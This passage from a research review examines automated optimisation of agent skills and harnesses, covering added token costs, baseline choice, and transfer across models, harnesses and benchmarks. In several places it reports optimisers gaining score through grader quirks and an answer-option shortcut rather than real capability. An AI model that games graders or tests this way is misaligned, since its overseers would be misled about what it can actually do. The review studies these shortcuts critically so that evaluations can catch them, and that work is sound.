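With a fixed text of 8,000 tokens and 800 new tokens per turn, 20 turns use 312,000 input tokens and 22 turns use 360,800, so 10% more turns means nearly 16% more input. In the experiments, 10% more turns came with about 14% to 16% more input tokens. For the DeepSeek skills, extra turns accounted for 73% of the increase and the text of the skill for 21%. The price may rise by less, because some services charge less for text they have recently processed.

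The extra turns come from the rules the optimisers write. Of 97 scored edits, 91 made the skill longer. About half of the rules in the DeepSeek edits told the agent to check its work again, and no rule with either model told it to read less. Other rules told it to act one step at a time. On AutomationBench with DeepSeek, the agent made 56% of its data changes in the same turn as another data change under the starting skill, compared with at most 0.3% under each learned skill. Some of this caution may be worth the extra turns, since two changes made in the same turn can overwrite each other.

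Validation did not stop input use from growing. Accepted edits raised it by about 10% on average, and rejected edits by about 14%. The team recommends penalising each edit for the turns it adds and letting the optimiser model delete and merge rules.

### Why the results differ

Yang and colleagues measured their main gains against using no skill, while the BiPA experiments started with a good skill. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. On AutomationBench with DeepSeek, SkillOpt's skill scored 5.3 points higher than no skill but 3.3 points lower than the starting skill.

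The BiPA team tested the effect of the starting point by giving SkillOpt and GEPA a three-word skill, "Solve the task." With Luna on AutomationBench, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 43.3% with SkillOpt and 44.4% with GEPA. The runs that began with the hand-written skill had reached 42.8% and 41.4%, so the large gains mostly made up for a poor start. Both final scores were still six or seven points above the unoptimised hand-written skill, perhaps because of a new rule to make changes one at a time. On τ³-bench, where the three-word skill already scored 65% to 68%, neither optimiser improved the score.

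*Evo-Bench* (2026) shows a similar pattern for harnesses. Models made large gains from a weak starting harness, including 34.8 points on search tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, but the best overall result was slightly below that of hand-built harnesses. On general tasks, two models beat the hand-built harness. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) started from a ready-made ALFWorld harness that scored 64.2%. With equal budgets, a GEPA-style optimiser also scored 64.2% and a more structured one scored 65.7%, a difference of two tasks.

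**Rules missing from the instructions.** An optimiser can gain a lot by learning a rule that the grader enforces but the task's instructions omit, such as the spreadsheet grader's requirement for stored values. The rule then helps on every new task with the same grader. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examines SkillsBench, a benchmark of agent skills, and finds that several of the largest gains are on tasks whose instructions omit such a rule. Terminal-Bench 2.1 offers fewer gains of this kind because its developers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, in part by correcting instructions that did not match the tests.

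A low score leaves room to improve only if the model can sometimes solve the tasks it usually fails. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) used Meta-Harness with GPT-OSS-20B on LawBench, where a model predicts the charges in legal cases. The success rate for a single attempt at a test task rose by 25.1 points. But when the agent had 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the number it solved at least once rose only from 53 to 56. Most of the gain came from solving the same tasks more reliably, which is valuable when the agent gets only one attempt.

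The learned skills in the BiPA experiments did not expand what the agent could solve either. If a task counts as solvable when at least one of three runs solves it, a total of 57 tasks became solvable with the learned skills and 62 stopped being solvable. There was also little room to make the agent more reliable. With DeepSeek and the starting skill, results varied between repeated runs on only one of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, 16 of the 75 τ³-bench tasks and 22 of the 120 AutomationBench tasks. The agent solved each of the other tasks either every time or never.

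A new harness can sometimes make a task solvable by giving the model better information. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, one question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question in its second search and never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name it had just discovered, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

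Small test sets can hide real gains. In the research-agent study by Lumer and colleagues, the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks. The gain of 0.079 was more than five standard errors on 500 tasks, but would have been about 1.4 standard errors on 34 tasks, the number Wang and colleagues used. Test set size matters less for the BiPA average, which combines 16 skills and makes an average gain above 1.6 points unlikely.

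## Transfer to other models, harnesses and benchmarks

The tests on unseen tasks kept the model, the harness and the benchmark the same. Developers often need to change one of them, for example when a better model comes out, and would rather reuse a skill than optimise it again.

If a skill optimised with one model still helps another, its rules probably describe the tasks and don't just correct the first model's habits. If it still helps in another harness, the rules don't depend on one set of tools and commands. Another benchmark has different tasks and usually a different grader, so a gain there suggests that the rules suit that kind of work in general.

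The spreadsheet rule about writing fixed values should pass the first two tests, because the grader stays the same. On a benchmark that recalculates each workbook before grading it, the rule would not help and could do harm.

### Skills with another model

Yang and colleagues moved SkillOpt's skills unchanged to new settings. In the table below, a "direct" skill is one that SkillOpt optimised in the target setting. Scores are percentages of test tasks solved, and the last column is the transferred skill's gain divided by the direct skill's gain. The agent used GPT-5.5 in the four rows about coding agents.

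| From | To | Benchmark | No skill | Transferred | Direct | Share of direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 140% |
| Codex | Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 102% |
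| Claude Code | Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 | 76% |
| Codex | Claude Code | LiveMath | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 | 10% |
| Claude Code | Codex | LiveMath | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 | 30% |

Every transferred skill beat having no skill, but the gains varied widely. GPT-5.4's spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9.4 points, most of the gain from direct optimisation. It raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by only 3.0 points, or about eight tasks, which could be chance. GPT-5.4-nano did much better when it acted as its own optimiser model, reaching 35.4%. GPT-5.4-mini reached 43.2% that way, slightly less than with the transferred skill.

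The LiveMath results for the smaller models are hard to interpret. The questions have five answer options, so guessing should score about 20%. GPT-5.4-mini scored below that without the transferred skill and slightly below it with the skill. GPT-5.4-nano's gain of 5.6 points is about seven questions. Even a large gain would not prove that the skill improved the models' mathematics, because the answer-option shortcut that Ding and colleagues found works for any model.

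*SkillAdam* reports a broader test of GPT-5.4-mini on six benchmarks, using skills optimised with GPT-5.5. The model averaged 63.1% with SkillOpt's skills and 67.8% with SkillAdam's. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.9% with no skill and 64.3% with skills that SkillOpt optimised directly for it. If the two papers used the same tasks, SkillOpt's transferred skills kept about 92% of the gain from direct optimisation.

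The SkillAdam paper summarises these results with a "retention ratio", the target model's score divided by the source model's, which was 81.3% for SkillAdam and 76.2% for SkillOpt. This is a poor measure of transfer because a skill that had no effect on either model would have a ratio of about 80%. When neither model has a skill, GPT-5.4-mini scores about 80% as much as GPT-5.5.

Skills can also transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) optimised spreadsheet skills with GPT-5.4-nano and used them with GPT-5.4. The transferred skill from its own method scored 71.8%, compared with 69.4% for one optimised directly with GPT-5.4. SkillOpt's transferred skill scored 53.2%. *SkillBoost* (2026) reports that skills optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 beat human-written ones on four benchmarks when used with two other models, by varying margins.

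Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *SKILL.PNG* when they moved SkillOpt skills between small open models. They used GPT-6 Luna to optimise one skill per benchmark for Qwen3.5-4B, then gave the skills to Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3. All three models improved on SearchQA, by 1.9 to 5.9 points, but none improved significantly on tool use, travel planning or LiveMath.

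On travel planning, direct SkillOpt skills raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen3.5-9B by about 17 points each, so both models had plenty of room to improve. But the skill from Qwen3.5-4B had raised that model's own score by only 3.1 points, so it may have contained little useful advice. The LiveMath skill had even lowered the score of its source model. The clearest failure of transfer is on tool use, where a gain of 6.7 points on the source model did not carry over.

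Seeth and colleagues also optimised images to replace text skills, adjusting the pixels by gradient descent while the model stayed frozen. An image optimised for Qwen3.5-4B did almost nothing for the other three models. An image optimised for Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma together raised Gemma's scores by 12 to 35 points on three benchmarks but did not help the other two models. Text seems to transfer better than pixels, perhaps because every model can read it.

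### Harnesses with another model

Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness to improve a mathematics agent that can look up solved problems in a library of more than 500,000. The harness code decides which solutions to show the model. The search tested 109 versions of this code on 250 olympiad-level problems, and Lee and colleagues chose one by its score with GPT-OSS-20B. They then tested that version with five models on 200 new problems, with three attempts at each problem.

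Average accuracy rose 4.7 points, from 34.1% without the library to 38.8% with it. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness. The four new models gained about 5.1 points on average and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3.0, so there is no sign that the harness suits only GPT-OSS-20B.

Most of the benefit comes from having the library of solved problems. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 3.4 points higher than no library, and the optimised code scored only 1.3 points higher than BM25. If the variance of a single attempt averages 0.1, randomness in the models' answers alone gives this 1.3-point difference a standard error of 0.8 points. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a search based on similarity of meaning also beat the optimised harness by 2.2 points. These results are good evidence that looking up solved problems helps several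 models, but much weaker evidence that the optimiser found a better way to look them up.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) optimised a harness with GPT-5.4, starting from one with only a shell, and then ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks, and from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used for optimisation. The larger gain on the tasks used for optimisation suggests that some of the task-specific fitting carried over to the new model.

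### Skills in another harness

The largest gain in the SkillOpt table is for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. With the spreadsheet skill optimised in Codex, its score rose 59.7 points, from 22.1% to 81.8%. A skill optimised in Claude Code did about equally well, solving about four fewer tasks out of 280.

The size of this gain depends heavily on the low starting score. Without a skill, GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% of the same tasks in direct chat, nearly 20 points more than in Claude Code. With SkillOpt's direct skills, the scores were much closer, at 80.7% in direct chat, 80.4% in Claude Code and 85.0% in Codex. Measured from the direct-chat starting score, the transferred skill's final score would have been a gain of 40 points instead of 59.7.

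EvoSkill, another skill optimiser, reached 75.0% in Claude Code, 6.8 points below the skill transferred from Codex. A hand-written skill reached 37.1% there, down from 72.9% in direct chat. A skill that works well in one setting therefore does not always work well in another, which makes the Codex skill's result more impressive. Yang and colleagues attribute that result to the skill's rules about inspecting the workbook, checking formulas and writing fixed values.

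On LiveMath, transferred skills helped far less than skills optimised directly in the target harness. Codex's skill raised Claude Code's score by 1.6 points, compared with 15.7 from direct optimisation. Claude Code's skill raised Codex's score by 12.8 points, compared with 43.2. A developer who changes harness should probably optimise again for mathematics.

### Skills and harnesses on another benchmark

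Yang and colleagues also tested a skill optimised on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, on another such set, Omni-MATH. GPT-5.4 improved by 3.7 points (from 56.6% to 60.3%), GPT-5.4-mini by 1.8 and GPT-5.4-nano by 1.3. Yang and colleagues report no skill optimised on Omni-MATH itself, so we don't know how much of the possible gain carried over.

All three changes are positive, but the smaller ones are hard to distinguish from chance. If outcomes with and without the skill differ on 20% of problems, it takes about 4,700 problems for a 1.3-point gain to reach two standard errors. The benchmarks are also closely related, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

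Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, using a text-classification harness that Meta-Harness had produced from three datasets about law, medical symptoms and chemistry. On test examples from those datasets, the harness scored 7.7 points higher than ACE, a hand-designed system that builds up a playbook of lessons. On nine new datasets, including financial text, news and product reviews, it led by only 2.9 points (73.1% to 70.2%). It was best or tied for best on six of the nine, so its method of choosing and presenting examples appears to have some value beyond the original three.

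A test on another benchmark can also expose shortcuts that work throughout the original one. Ding and colleagues recommend benchmarks whose test tasks differ meaningfully from those used for optimisation. Developers who want to keep the same tasks can instead use the method in *Bad Genius* (2026), which runs the harness on altered versions of them, designed so that a real improvement should persist but a shortcut may fail.

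### When only the extra cost transfers

The BiPA experiments, in which learned skills were on average no better than a good hand-written one, included nine transfer runs. In three, GPT-6-Luna used customer-service skills learned with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the other six, DeepSeek used its Terminal-Bench skills on business workflows, or its business-workflow skills on Terminal-Bench. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* reports that only one of the nine runs beat the hand-written starting skill, by 1.9 points. That difference matches solving 14 of 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with an average of 13.7 for the starting skill.

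With Luna, the three borrowed skills scored 3.6 to 6.2 points below the starting skill. Luna's own learned skills had done about as badly. Five of the six skills used on another benchmark scored 2.5 to 9.3 points below the starting skill.

The extra reading carried over much more reliably. This table shows input tokens per task relative to the starting skill:

| Skills learned on | In their original setting | Moved to | After the move |
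|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, DeepSeek | 1.09 to 1.22 | Luna | 1.08 to 1.38 |
| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | 1.34 to 1.43 | Business workflows | 1.24 to 1.49 |
| Business workflows, DeepSeek | 1.08 to 1.25 | Terminal-Bench | 1.00 to 1.22 |

The rules requiring the agent to recheck its work apply to almost any task, so the overhead they add transfers with the skill. These runs are good evidence that overhead transfers, but they provide less evidence about whether real gains would, because most of the skills had not improved the agent in their original setting.

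### From new instances to different games

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far gains extend by testing agents on tasks increasingly different from those they were optimised on. They used six games that mainly require exploration, reasoning or planning, and optimised agents on them with ACE, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) and HyperAgents, which edits the agent's code and may also edit its own improvement procedure. The benchmark generates games from templates, so they could change the instance, the difficulty or the game separately.

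The table shows how many combinations of method and game improved at each of the benchmark's five levels, G0 to G4. Xu and colleagues tested only HyperAgents at G4, in eight transfers between games.

| Level | What the agent is tested on | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | An instance from earlier in the optimisation | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
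| G3 | Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different main ability | 5 of 8 |

G0 compares the agent at two points during optimisation, while the other levels compare the final agent with the initial one. This difference may partly explain why fewer agents improved on familiar instances than on new ones.

Gains usually extended to new and harder instances of the same game. Gains on a different game were unreliable, and useless edits would also produce an improvement there about half the time. With all three methods, optimising on the reasoning game Hero improved an agent's play on Sweepmine, another reasoning game, but optimising on Sweepmine slightly lowered its score on Hero.

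Some individual results look more dramatic than they are. Xu and colleagues divide each gain by the distance between the starting score and a reference score:

(final score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

When the starting score is close to the reference, a tiny change in score produces a large change in the percentage. HyperAgents achieved 109% on Farm after optimising on Combat, compared with 100% after optimising on Farm itself, but the actual scores were 1.191 and 1.179. The published figures imply that the reference was HyperAgents' own final score on Farm, which would make the 100% automatic. Two of the games had only five test tasks each, so their results are especially uncertain.

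General wording did not ensure that rules transferred to other games. A language model classified 36.5% of HyperAgents' final rules as useful beyond the game at hand, compared with 14.2% of ACE's and 7.8% of AHE's. But HyperAgents improved in only two of six cases on another game that needs the same ability, while ACE improved in four and AHE in three.

### Training on mixed tasks

If optimising on one game or benchmark produces rules that are too narrow, an obvious remedy is to optimise on several at once. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* did this with software, office and customer-service tasks, among others. In each of five rounds, an agent attempted 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, then edited the harness it was running on. The starting harness had only 49 lines of code. There was no validation gate, so a new version only had to run and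 stay within a limit on added lines.

The gains on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks depended on the model:

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (three runs) | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

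The first three harnesses roughly matched Codex or Claude Code. Luna's harness shortened the conversation too aggressively and sometimes deleted the user's request. The agent then inspected its surroundings repeatedly until it ran out of time. Luna treated these long runs as repetition and cut the history further. Mixing the tasks did not prevent this, although many of the failures came from the interactive tasks.

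One of GPT-5.6 Sol's harnesses was then tested on five benchmarks it had never used. Its average score rose by 12.5 points, from 58.5 to 70.9, close to Codex's 71.2. Nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting harness had put entire command outputs into the conversation, which exceeded the model's input limit and ended 65 of the tasks. The new harness truncated long outputs, and the agent solved 57 of those 65 tasks. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero. Fixing a basic fault can therefore help on a very different benchmark, but only if the fault also causes failures there.

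*Evo-Bench* also has models develop one harness for several kinds of work. The models optimise the harness on 160 tasks, and the final test uses 448 others from the same five benchmarks. All nine models gained at least 12.5 points on search tasks, but on office tasks the changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3. The starting harness had a shell but no dedicated web-search tool, so adding one was an obvious improvement for search. The office tasks seemed to need more specialised procedures.

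The team split each benchmark randomly, so these gains don't show transfer to distant tasks. The team also favoured tasks on which better harnesses tend to score higher, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on a random sample. In a further experiment, meant to show that the harnesses suit different models, the team ran the optimisation again for each new model. This tests whether the optimisation process works with several models, but not whether a harness optimised for one model works with another.

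Optimising on mixed tasks doesn't necessarily produce general rules either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best overall score on Evo-Bench, wrote a router that sends each kind of task to its own prompts and tools. This is sensible, but it helps less with kinds of task the router doesn't recognise. In another run, with GLM-5.2 as the agent's model, a new harness raised the search score from 18.0 to 38.3 but lowered the general-task score from 73.4 to 46.9, a loss that an average over all the tasks would have hidden.

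Neither study compared mixed training with the same amount of training on one benchmark, so the benefit of mixing benchmarks remains unproven. Xu and colleagues used HyperAgents to compare training schedules within single games. On Combat, training on varied instances of medium difficulty gave a score of 1.314 on hard test instances, compared with 0.507 for training repeatedly on one instance. Mixing difficulty levels gave 1.195, so varying the instances clearly helped, but widening the range of difficulty added no further gain. On Hero, mixing difficulty levels raised the score on medium instances and lowered it on hard ones.

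Later optimisation can also undo the benefits of earlier training. When GPT-5.6 Sol continued for two rounds on Claw-Eval, its score on that benchmark's image tasks rose by 10.4 points, but its average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points, including a drop from 47 to 38 on GAIA2. A new rule had made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete. The optimiser had rerun some old tasks as a safeguard, but the sample it had before writing the rule included none from that category.
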